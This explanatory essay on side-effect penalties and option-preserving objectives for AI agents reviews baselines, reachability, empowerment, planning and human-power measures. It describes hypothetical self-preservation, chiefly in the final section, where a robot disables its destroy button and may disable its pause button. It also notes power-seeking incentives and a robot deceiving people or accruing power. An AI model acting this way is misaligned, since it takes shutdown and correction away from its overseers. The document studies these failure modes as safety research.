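The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that this would work for ambitious tasks. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, the people it saves will live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. The designer would need to reward all these consequences, or the agent would have a reason to undo them. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer.

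*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three more objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also outweigh real damage in the states that follow. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns points gradually. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

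Vika suggests another fix for cases where the designer can't write such a reward. The comparison starts from the initial state, as with the inaction baseline, but restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. The agent going to the shop earns nothing until it arrives, so leaving the door open counts against it for the whole trip. The agent at the conveyor belt earns its reward when it removes the vase, and from then on the baseline includes a safe vase.

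This works only if rewards are rare. If the designer gives the agent a point for each step towards the shop, the comparison restarts when the agent is just outside the open door, and the agent again has no reason to close it. The designer also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end, to catch damage that hasn't happened yet.

Filan's example of a nuclear power plant is harder. We want the agent to build the plant and clean up its pollution. If the comparison restarts when the plant is finished, the agent can be penalised at that moment for the pollution a rollout predicts, so it has a reason to fit filters beforehand. But afterwards the pollution is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to clean it up.

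*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* proposes drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave the consequences of reaching its goal in place but could undo everything else. This handles the two simple cases. The agent couldn't destroy the vase, which survives because the agent took it off the belt, but it could close the door, since the open door isn't a result of reaching the shop. The method doesn't handle the power plant, because the pollution and the electricity are both consequences of the finished plant. To separate them, the designer has to say which consequences people want.

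In 2023, Naiff and Goel proposed limiting how far back the comparison goes. The agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps, and the designer compares that plan with doing nothing for the same period. Within this window, the agent has a reason to close any door it opens. But it can still gain by undoing its task, and the comparison misses damage that happens after the window ends.

They accept this compromise because they think reversing a recent change usually does little harm, but reversing an old one can do a lot. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago, people may since have bought houses on the far side. An agent with the inaction baseline would still have a reason to remove the bridge. A window of a day would remove that reason, but it would also remove any reason to repair damage from last week.

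### When doing nothing is a poor default

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but can be fatal for a driver. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent stopped acting at any moment. The stepwise baseline is therefore a crashed car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. If the penalty counts all changes, the agent is even penalized for keeping the car on the road, because that deviates from the crash.

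*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving when the agent starts. If the agent then sends no commands, the car crashes. It helps to compare outcomes instead with a world in which the AI never switched on, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, because in that world the human would have kept driving.

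The designer could also replace inaction with an ordinary safe policy, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the particular task, and writing one for each task takes expert knowledge and time. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, and penalising the agent for departing from it. The default would then depend on the training, so if the policy learned from careless drivers, careless driving would be the default.

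Another commenter proposed comparing both braking and not braking with the *current* state, since killing a pedestrian changes much more than stopping a car. Turner liked the idea but thought it gave the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now, so being switched off would count as a large loss.

Doing nothing can also mean letting someone die. Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline represents what happens by default rather than what should happen. A bad outcome of inaction isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. When a reader of Krakovna's post asked whether a measure should treat killing someone by inaction differently, she replied that a death that would have happened without the agent isn't part of its impact.

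That is a reasonable limit for a clause meant to prevent damage, and a designer who wants rescues can ask for them in the task. But a penalty on all changes, unlike a penalty on losses alone, discourages rescue. If a household robot catches a child at the top of the stairs, everything the child can do afterwards is a change from the baseline.

Krakovna's reply is less convincing when people depend on the agent. Suppose a pool replaces its human lifeguard with a robot, and the robot watches a swimmer drown. The robot has caused no harm compared with a robot that stands idle, but it has left the swimmer without a lifeguard compared with a pool that never bought it. A designer who gives an agent someone else's duties should therefore compare the agent's effects with what would happen if that person still performed them.

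Some agents have no obvious idle action. Krakovna told AXRP that simulated worlds usually include one but that doing nothing is poorly defined in the real world. Naiff and Goel suggest using any output that people would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string of text. But an empty output can still have effects. If a program controls a boiler, sending no command might leave the boiler at its last setting or trigger a safety timer that turns the heating off. The designer has to find out which happens and decide whether that outcome is a suitable comparison.

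The inaction baseline also becomes less useful the longer an agent runs. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a world in which the agent never acted drifts further from the real one until it no longer seems relevant. The agent also has to know how much time has passed, since it must compare the two worlds at the same moment. Krakovna suggests calculating a single penalty at the start, by simulating both the agent's whole plan and the world in which it does nothing. This would require a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only predictions of what happens when the agent does nothing.

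### Chance, chaos and harmless change

Both inaction baselines compare the real world with one particular alternative, and chaos soon makes the two diverge whatever the agent does. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* warns that the agent may then do nothing unless β is very low, and that a low β may allow real damage.

The problem is worst when typical actions, such as moving around, have chaotic effects, because the agent needs those actions for almost everything. A heavy penalty does little harm if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since a more capable agent can foresee more of the changes it will cause. A designer can't solve this by making the agent worse at prediction, because the agent needs to predict damage to avoid it.

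The proposed remedy is to compare probabilities, averaged over all outside disturbances. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the robot crosses the room, crossing adds nothing to the penalty, even though it changes which storms occur. In 2021, the paper reported no known working method based on this idea, though the idea resembles the forecasts Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed.

However, averaging conflicts with a remedy that Krakovna and colleagues suggested. In their example, a person has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, and they proposed comparing two worlds with the same chance events. If the designer instead compares only the probability of a broken vase, a robot could always block the person, then break the vase itself one time in ten, and incur no penalty because the probability would still be 10%. Matching the chance events would catch this robot, but if the weather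 is chaotic, the two worlds would still diverge after the robot's first step.

Even with a suitable baseline, an impact penalty may not distinguish good changes from bad ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each unit of waste beyond what an idle plant would release. Suppose two processes are equally productive, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases two tonnes of oxygen. The AI chooses the poison at every penalty weight low enough for the plant to run. A penalty on all changes would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

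## Deciding which options count

The AI in the chemical plant chose a tonne of poison over two tonnes of oxygen because its penalty measured waste in tonnes. An option-preserving objective also needs a unit, usually a state or a goal. The designer's choice of which differences between situations to record determines how many states there are and how large each loss of options looks.

### Ten dead light switches

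Suppose a robot earns 10 points for plastering over a disconnected panel of light switches. The direct route breaks a vase that nobody can mend, and a detour around the vase loses the robot 1 point. The robot also incurs a penalty called undiscounted relative reachability, which is the share of all states that it makes unreachable compared with doing nothing.

If the designer describes the house only by whether the vase is intact, the house has two states. Breaking the vase makes the intact state unreachable, which gives a deviation of 0.5, while plastering changes nothing in the description. The robot takes the detour whenever β is above 2.

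Now someone adds the ten switches to the description. Each can point up or down, which multiplies the number of states by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to give 2,048. Once plaster covers the switches, nobody can move them again.

| Plan | States still reachable | Deviation | Total at β = 3, vase only | Total at β = 3, with switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 of 2,048 | 0.9995 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Detour | 2 of 2,048 | 0.9990 | 9 | 6.0 |

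The robot now breaks the vase, because doing so adds only 1/2,048 to a deviation that is already close to 1. Raising β doesn't help, because the robot stops plastering altogether when β is a little above 10, and the detour beats the direct route only when β is above 2,048.

Both descriptions of the house are accurate. The second is more detailed, and it may include the switches only because the robot's camera can see them. The designer could easily miss the problem in testing. If a task leaves the switches alone, breaking the vase still makes exactly half of the states unreachable, so the penalty works as before.

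One response is to count goals that many states satisfy. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) define a goal as reaching any state in some set, such as all the states in which the vase is whole. They considered making each goal a single state, but thought such goals would behave badly when someone refines the model of the world.

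With goals of this kind, the ten switches add twenty goals ("switch 1 is up", "switch 1 is down" and so on) to the two about the vase. Plastering rules out ten of the 22, and breaking the vase rules out one more. The switches therefore outweigh the vase by ten to one, down from about two thousand to one. This is still not quite enough, because the robot prefers the detour only when β is above 22, and it stops working at 20.

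A designer still has to choose which sets of states count as goals. If every possible set counted, almost every goal would remain attainable after the vase broke, because almost every set contains at least one state with a broken vase. In the house with switches, breaking the vase would rule out only one goal in $2^{1024}$.

### When more freedom just means more options

Economists have studied a similar problem in trying to say when one menu of options offers a person more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms, or conditions that a ranking should satisfy. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives them these names:

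- *Simple anonymity*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Simple strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Simple independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three conditions, and it ranks menus by the number of options on them. For example, if the options are drinks, tea alone offers as much freedom as coffee alone by anonymity. Adding juice to both menus keeps them tied, so tea and juice offer as much as coffee and juice. Juice alone also ties with milk alone, so adding coffee to both shows that coffee and juice tie with coffee and milk. Repeating these steps shows that all pairs tie. By monotonicity, any pair offers more freedom than a single drink, and adding a third drink to both shows that three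 offer more than two. The same argument works for menus of any size.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle". Foster relaxes the axioms one at a time to see which is responsible for it. If adding an option may leave freedom unchanged, the only other possible ranking is one in which all menus tie. If removing an option that two menus share may also change how they compare, the designer can stop counting at some maximum, so that a sixth drink, for example, adds nothing. Anonymity is the axiom that keeps the ranking from depending on anything but the number of options.

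There are two obvious objections to counting options. First, some options are nearly the same. A blue mug hardly adds to a person's freedom if an otherwise identical green one is already on the shelf. Foster mentions a 1993 proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to look at how dissimilar the options are instead of how many there are. Second, some options are worthless, so someone who can drink tea gains nothing from also being allowed to drink dishwater.

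Keeping the axioms while leaving out worthless options leads to a contradiction. If dishwater adds nothing to tea, then tea and dishwater together offer as much freedom as tea alone. By anonymity, tea alone offers as much freedom as dishwater alone. So tea and dishwater together would offer no more freedom than dishwater alone, although being allowed tea is clearly an improvement. The solution is to give up anonymity and judge how good the options are.

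Foster thinks counting options is reasonable when we have very little information. If we can't tell one option from another, ignoring their quality is a weak criticism of the measure. But we usually know something about what people prefer, and ignoring that is hard to justify.

This is awkward for a protective clause, which is supposed to work when the designer doesn't know what people value. That ignorance is the best justification for counting options, but counting requires a list of distinct options, and the light switch example shows that the count depends heavily on who writes the list.

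### Flexibility under uncertain tastes

If we know exactly what someone wants, we can simply judge a menu by its best option instead of counting its options. Foster objects with the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, a society in which she can only be a civil engineer is as good for her as one that offers many careers.

The other careers matter more if Jill isn't sure what she will want. Foster notes the similarity to David Kreps's 1979 analysis of flexibility, in which extra options are valuable because of uncertainty that has yet to be resolved. Foster also describes a version by Kenneth Arrow that assigns a probability to each taste the person may turn out to have. In its simplest form, the value of a menu $A$ is

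$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in A} u_i(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of taste $i$ and $u_i(x)$ is how much a person with that taste values option $x$. The formula finds the best option for each taste and averages the results.

Suppose a guest has a 70% chance of wanting tea and a 30% chance of wanting coffee. Her preferred drink is worth 10 to her, the other is worth 4, and dishwater is worth 0. A menu with only tea is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 8.2. Adding coffee raises this to 10. Adding dishwater or a second identical pot of tea instead leaves it at 8.2. The formula therefore avoids both objections to counting options, but only because someone has supplied the probabilities and values.

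If the designer doesn't know which tastes are more likely and treats them all as equally likely, the formula can again amount to counting options, as Foster points out. Suppose each taste gives every option an independent random score between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ options then scores $k/(k+1)$ on average, which depends only on the number of options.

The engineers' penalties resemble these ideas in several ways. The comparison below is the author's interpretation, and the resemblance is only partial.

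| Measure | Closest idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | The best option for one known taste | The taste is always for the baseline state |
| Relative reachability | Counting options | Counts only the options lost from the baseline's menu |
| Attainable utility | The best option for each of several tastes | Adds up the changes for each taste separately |
| Future-task bonus | The expected value of the best option | With the filter, gives no credit for options the baseline lacks |

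An attainable-utility penalty that counts only losses is an even closer match for a cautious ranking that Foster discusses. In this ranking, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good for *every* taste the person might have. If we treat each auxiliary goal as a possible taste, the penalty is zero exactly when the agent's current menu passes this test against the baseline's. The ranking does not order two menus when each is better for some taste. The penalty must still be a number, so it adds up the losses, and the designer has to decide how much each goal counts.

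### Empowerment and swapped options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of control that doesn't refer to any goals. For a single choice of action, Heitzig and Potham write it as the largest possible *mutual information* between the action $a$ and the resulting state $s'$. Written out in terms of entropy, it is

$$E = \max_{\pi} I_\pi(a; s') = \max_{\pi}\bigl[H_\pi(s') - H_\pi(s' \mid a)\bigr]$$

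Here $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action. $H_\pi(s')$ is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows which action the actor chose, and $H_\pi(s' \mid a)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. Suppose an actor has four actions:

- If each reliably leads to a different state, $E = \log_2 4 - 0 = 2$ bits.
- If each leads to one of the same four states at random, $E = 2 - 2 = 0$ bits.

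When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the actor can bring about, so it ranks sets of options in the same order as counting those states does.

The logarithm helps a little with the light switches. A robot that could set all ten switches and decide whether to break the vase would have 11 bits of empowerment over the 2,048 states. Plastering over the panel would remove 10 bits, and breaking the vase would remove 1, whatever happened to the switches. The irrelevant switches would still count ten times as much as the vase.

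Since only the number of states matters, empowerment doesn't change when the actor loses one state and gains another. In the sushi example from Krakovna and colleagues, the robot swaps the dish on the belt for a vase. To simplify, suppose that before the swap, the robot could choose whether to break the vase, but the dish was certain to be lost. After the swap, the vase is broken, and the robot can choose whether to keep the dish.

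| | States the robot can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the swap | vase whole and dish gone; vase broken and dish gone | 1 bit |
| After the swap | vase broken and dish kept; vase broken and dish gone | 1 bit |

A penalty on lost empowerment is therefore zero, even though nobody can have a whole vase any more. Relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.25, because one of the four combinations of vase and dish was reachable in the baseline and no longer is.

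This indifference follows from anonymity. If one option is as good as any other, losing a vase and gaining a dish leaves a person just as free. Relative reachability avoids this by favouring the options available in the baseline. If the baseline were the situation after the swap, swapping back (where possible) would also give a deviation of 0.25. Relative reachability still doesn't measure whether the vase or the dish is more valuable.

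Empowerment also doesn't measure whether a person can reliably get a particular result. Suppose a person chooses between two coin tosses, one for tea or coffee and the other for juice or milk. The person could get any of four drinks, but one bit of uncertainty remains after the choice, so empowerment is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the person can choose tea or coffee directly.

Most people would rather have the second choice. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by raising the probability of attaining each goal to a power ζ above 1 and adding up the results. With ζ at 2, the coin tosses count as 4 × 0.25, or one option, and the certain drinks count as two. The designer therefore has to decide how much less an unreliable option should count, as well as which options are distinct.

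### How much the designer has to know

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight in relative reachability, because people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They think an agent could learn these weights from human feedback.

Weights work best if the designer first groups states that differ only in irrelevant ways. In the house with the switches, weighting single states is clumsy because it requires knowing in advance which way the switches will point when the plaster covers them. It is easier to treat all the states in which the vase is whole as one state. The vase then counts for half of the total again.

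Merging requires someone to know which differences matter, but often not which state is better. The designer can record whether the vase is whole without saying that a whole vase is preferable, because a robot that preserves options will already avoid damage it can't undo. A state-preserving clause that permits improvements would also need the designer to specify which state is better. Preserving options loses this advantage when the options exclude each other. If the robot must permanently convert a spare room into either a nursery or a workshop, the designer has to give more weight to the one that matters more.

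A clause with weights only partly serves its original purpose, which was to protect things nobody had thought to mention. If unmentioned differences get no weight, the clause ignores the family photograph that everyone forgot. If they get full weight until someone rules them out, the clause gives the photograph some protection, but it also protects the dead switches, and enough of them can outweigh the photograph.

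The designer could instead learn the auxiliary goals from people, by asking them or by studying their behaviour and how they arrange their homes. This requires the most knowledge of human values, including what these particular people want. Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects in general. They expected this to depend on how varied the supervised situations were and how well the agent generalised from them. They thought a built-in penalty would be more reliable, though combining it with human oversight might reduce how much people have to teach the agent.

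The protective clause can still be useful as a safety margin around a learned objective, even though an agent that has learned what people want could pursue it directly. The clause relies on a list of things people might want, which can be much rougher than a complete objective. For example, the list doesn't have to specify how many broken vases a quicker delivery is worth. Including a goal that nobody has usually makes the agent too cautious, which is less serious than leaving out a goal that someone does have. However, the clause no longer works without knowledge of people's values.

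Random auxiliary goals seem to need no such knowledge, and five of them were enough in one small grid. But if each goal scores every state independently, the penalty in effect counts reachable states. Suppose a robot is delivering a box, a detour that loses 1 point would save the vase, and the penalty is β times the average drop in the best reachable score, without a scale term. If the description includes only the vase, breaking it lowers the average from 2/3 to 1/2, so β has to be above 6 for the robot to take the detour. If the description also includes ten working switches, the drop is about 0.0005 and β has to be above roughly 2,050, even though the robot never touches a switch. The designer doesn't have to write down any values, but the choice of what to include in the description still affects how heavily breaking the vase is penalized.

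The remaining approach is to list future tasks that people might plausibly want done. Krakovna and colleagues made all the tasks equally likely when they tested their future-task bonus in 2020, so they had not yet used any knowledge of which tasks were plausible. Heitzig and Potham want a wide range of possible human goals, and suggest deriving them from what language models and similar systems have learned about people in general. They avoid learning what any particular person currently wants, because preferences change and different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Their experiment used all the open squares of a small grid as the possible goals, so it did not test whether a language model can supply a good list.

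This looks like the best compromise of the four. It uses knowledge of people in general, which is much easier to get than the preferences of one household, and it can protect things the designer never thought of. For example, a language model would probably include keeping family photographs and would have little reason to include the positions of dead light switches. It is less likely to know that the papers on a particular desk are in an order only their owner understands, so the robot would have to ask about them.

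## Deciding whose options are preserved

Even with a good list of goals, a formula has to measure how well a particular person or agent could achieve them. Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus all measure how well the AI agent could. The instruction "keep future options open" doesn't specify whether the options are the agent's or people's.

Whose options are preserved often makes no difference. If a robot breaks a vase, nobody can put flowers in it, including the robot. But robots and people have different abilities. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still use the object later, so a penalty on its own lost options stays at zero, but people too short to reach the shelf can no longer use it. The opposite can also happen. If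 a robot gives its owner the only key to a room, it is penalized for losing access to the room, even though the owner has gained access.

### When the agent protects its own options

An agent rewarded for keeping its own options open has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. The penalty on gains in attainable utility was meant to counter this incentive.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (first posted in 2019) that a similar tendency exists even when the objective doesn't mention options. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or drive to a workshop and settle for good at one of its three benches. Each of these four final states gives a fixed reward per step, and the robot plans so far ahead that only the final state matters. If the rewards are 10, 7, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. The off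 state gets the 10 in six of these, and in the other 18 the robot does better by going to the workshop. The same holds for any four different numbers. With 99 benches, the robot would switch itself off under only 1% of the assignments.

The general theorem uses the same kind of counting. Suppose that every outcome the agent could settle into after action A has a counterpart among those it could settle into after action B, and that B also leads to further possibilities. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states will favour B as will favour A. Turner and his coauthors define an agent's power, roughly, as its average attainable utility over a range of goals, so the favoured action is usually also the one that keeps more power.

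This is a result about how many reward functions favour an action, and designers don't pick reward functions at random. A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can give the off state the reward of 10. The theorem also assumes an agent that acts optimally in a fully known environment with the right symmetry, and it applies most strongly to agents that plan far ahead. If the benches are twenty steps away and the off switch is one, a short-sighted robot may well switch itself off. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to many agents that don't act optimally, but they still had to count over possible settings of the agent. The theorems are a reason to check for power-seeking, but they don't predict that a particular trained system will seek power.

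An option-preserving objective can turn this tendency into a direct incentive. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for each final state the robot can still reach. The robot now gains by going to the workshop and never settling at a bench, even under some assignments that would otherwise have led it to switch itself off. If the bonus is large enough, this is true under all of them.

### What other agents can still do

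Klassen and colleagues measure what *other* agents can do after the robot has finished. They work in symbolic planning, where a program describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false, and each action by the facts it requires, adds and removes. They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change to a fact that the robot's goal didn't mention. ("Fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change.)
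- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal with its own actions before the robot acted, but no longer can.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's particular way of achieving a goal no longer works, even if a different way would.

An objective preserves future options rather than the present state if it penalises the robot for blocking goals instead of for changing facts. The designer supplies a list of goals, each paired with an agent that might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight. The robot looks for a plan that minimises the total weight of the pairs whose goals it blocks. If each weight is the probability that the paired agent will act next and pursue that goal, the robot minimises the chance of blocking the next agent's goal. A designer who wants to protect people's freedom to choose can also give weight to goals that nobody is likely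 to pursue.

In one of their test problems, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean up at most three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. With no protective clause, the truck changes 17 facts and blocks all three goals. The plan that minimises changed facts changes only 13 but still blocks all three goals, because cleaning a square doesn't help an animal whose route is still oily elsewhere. The plan that minimises blocked goals blocks only one. The beaver can reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different route.

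Preserving facts can even leave others worse off. In a problem adapted from Floortile, a standard planning benchmark, the plan that minimised changed facts changed only two, compared with six for the ordinary plan, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open.

To find out which goals a plan blocks, the planner reaches the robot's own goal and saves the resulting state. It then tries to achieve each of the other agents' goals, using only that agent's actions and starting from the saved state each time. Each failure adds a penalty to the plan. Ordinary plans blocked at least one goal in five of the twelve test problems, three of which were versions of the same problem. The goal-preserving plans blocked only the one goal in the truck problem. They took 14 to 97 seconds to find, while ordinary plans took about half a second.

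Because the planner checks each goal separately, it can miss conflicts between goals. Suppose a robot cooks in a shared kitchen and leaves a single egg. One housemate could still make pancakes and another could still fry an egg, so the planner counts both goals as preserved, even though only one of them can use the egg. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't look ahead to sequences of goals, and that it assumes the other agents wait until the robot has finished. The designer also has to know what the other agents can do, which isn't necessary if the robot measures only its own abilities.

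### Leaving decisions to the user

An assistant can leave a person's options open without any list of goals if it stops when the person has a decision to make. Many programmers use software that suggests the next piece of code, and a long suggestion may settle questions that the programmer wanted to think about. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write the predictable part and then stop. They build each training example in three steps:

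1. They cut a finished program at a random point.
2. A language model estimates how likely the program's actual continuation was, given only the text before the cut.
3. They keep the longest stretch of that continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that stretch and no more.

The length they keep is

$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

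where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate and $\eta$ sets the threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the probability of the whole stretch has to stay above $2^{-0.32}$, or about 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens (short pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.83, and all four have a probability of 0.25, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

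Predictability is connected to empowerment because a predictable choice has little influence on what happens next. The mutual information between a programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If everyone would have written the same thing, the programmer gives up almost no control by letting the assistant write it.

A choice can be hard to predict without being important. A variable's name, for example, is hard to guess but usually unimportant, so the assistant may stop for decisions nobody cares about. The assistant also follows what programmers usually write, so if 95% of them would write "less than" at some point and this programmer needs "less than or equal to", it is likely to complete the line wrongly.

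Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model, Gemma 3 27B, playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. With an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative they tried. Two other assistants solved about 17% to 18% with this training and at most about 10% without it. When a different model played the programmer, the advantage was sometimes much smaller. In one case, the pair solved 21.8% compared with 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

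They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a programming problem with the new assistant and with an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, and 78% said they preferred the new one. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted.

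However, the untrained assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long on average, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from stopping at the right places and how much from writing less. It does show that people can prefer an assistant that does less for them, which a measure based only on finished work could miss.

### A measure of what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham apply the idea much more widely. They want an AI system to measure how much *everyone* it affects can achieve, and to act so as to raise that amount. They also suggest using the measure as a constraint on a system with some other task, which would make it a protective clause. Their 2026 version builds the measure in four steps:

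| Quantity | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, $C_h^g$ | The discounted chance that person $h$ attains goal $g$ | – |
| Individual power, $I_h$ | How many goals the person can attain, in bits | $\log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta}$ |
| Everyone's power now, $P$ | Individual power combined, with most weight on people who have least | $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$ |
| Long-term power, $L$ | Power from now on | $-\log_2 \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma_r^{\,t}\, 2^{-\eta P_t}$ |

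Capability depends on how people really behave, including their mistakes, and on what the robot itself will do. As before, ζ is the power that favours reliable options. In the last row, $t$ counts steps from now, $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, and η sets how strongly the robot avoids periods in which people have little power. (The formula is a simplified case, in which another setting, for aversion to uncertainty, is 1.)

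The third step protects the people with the fewest options. Suppose ξ is 1, and one person can reliably attain two goals while another can attain eight. They have 1 bit and 3 bits of power respectively, and together they score 0.68. If they had 2 bits each, they would score 1, so the robot has a reason to make their power more equal.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that this can protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to 0. But the protection weakens as more people gain. With three people at 1 bit each, the robot would take away one person's last choice if that raised both of the others above 2 bits. The designer would have to set ξ to about 20 for the guarantee to hold against gains by a million others.

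The robot chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. If the strength of this preference is set to 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule over always taking the highest-scoring action because their formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might sacrifice those aspects.

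### How such a robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out several consequences mathematically, in toy models with one person and one robot. In one model, the robot decides how many options to offer. People make more mistakes when they have more options, and Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for those mistakes. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

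Suppose the person is ten times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other option. With $k$ options, they choose correctly with a probability of $10/(9+k)$. With ζ at 2, the robot maximises $k$ times the square of that probability:

| Options offered | Chance of choosing the wanted one | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.0 |

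The robot therefore offers nine options. That is better than thirty, but the person still gets the wrong one 44% of the time. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the best menu always leaves a person in this model choosing wrongly nearly half the time, unless they are very error-prone to begin with. A designer who finds this error rate too high can raise ζ. At 5, the robot would offer two options, and the person would get the right one 91% of the time.

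The same concern for mistakes explains why, in the earlier example with a 10% error rate, the robot does best with two rounds, the order itself and one confirmation. By the same formula, one round is enough at an error rate of 1%, and three are best at 20%. At 49%, the robot does best by obeying immediately, because the person would so often fail to confirm a correct order that asking would waste more time than it saved. A more patient robot, with a discount of 0.1% per step instead of 1%, asks for a second confirmation at a 10% error rate.

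The robot also has a reason to make binding promises. A person can't plan around an unlabelled button, but if the robot commits to fetching coffee whenever they press it, they can attain one more goal. With only a few buttons, the robot would choose the set of promises that best covers the person's possible goals. It therefore comes to follow instructions even though its objective doesn't mention obedience. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the robot can't break its promises.

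Heitzig and Potham also expect some less welcome behaviour, though they haven't analysed it formally. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. An objective about people's options limits the robot's power only if that power reduces those options.

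In their only experiment so far, reported in the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a person in a small grid where a locked door kept the person out of one part. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Opening the door let the person reach many more squares, so the robot didn't need to guess which one they wanted.

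### Why the robot disables one of its off switches

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with two buttons that it can enable or disable. One pauses the robot until the person restarts it, and the other destroys it. They find that the robot usually leaves the pause button enabled and usually disables the destroy button.

The measure counts each working button as an additional choice for the person, worth 1 bit. The robot's help also adds to the person's power. In an example with invented numbers, it raises that power from 2 bits to 4. At any step, there is a 10% chance that the person wants the robot paused and, if the destroy button works, a 1% chance that they press it. With ξ and η at 1, the robot loses $2^{-I}$ of reward at each step, where $I$ is the person's power at that step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before.

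| Buttons left on | Person's power while the robot runs | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 bits | 6.3 |
| Pause only | 5 bits | 4.1 |
| Pause and destroy | 6 bits | 13.5 |

The pause button is worth keeping because it gives the person an extra choice at every step and interrupts the robot's help in only one step in ten. The destroy button also adds a choice, but pressing it permanently removes the robot's help and both buttons. The robot would keep the destroy button only if it estimated that the person would almost never press it. If the chance of that were 1 in 10,000 per step, leaving both buttons on would give the lowest total penalty, 2.3.

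So an objective about *people's* options can still give a robot a reason to resist being switched off, namely its own usefulness. The more useful the robot thinks it is, the stronger this reason becomes, and if it thinks it is useful enough, it disables the pause button too.

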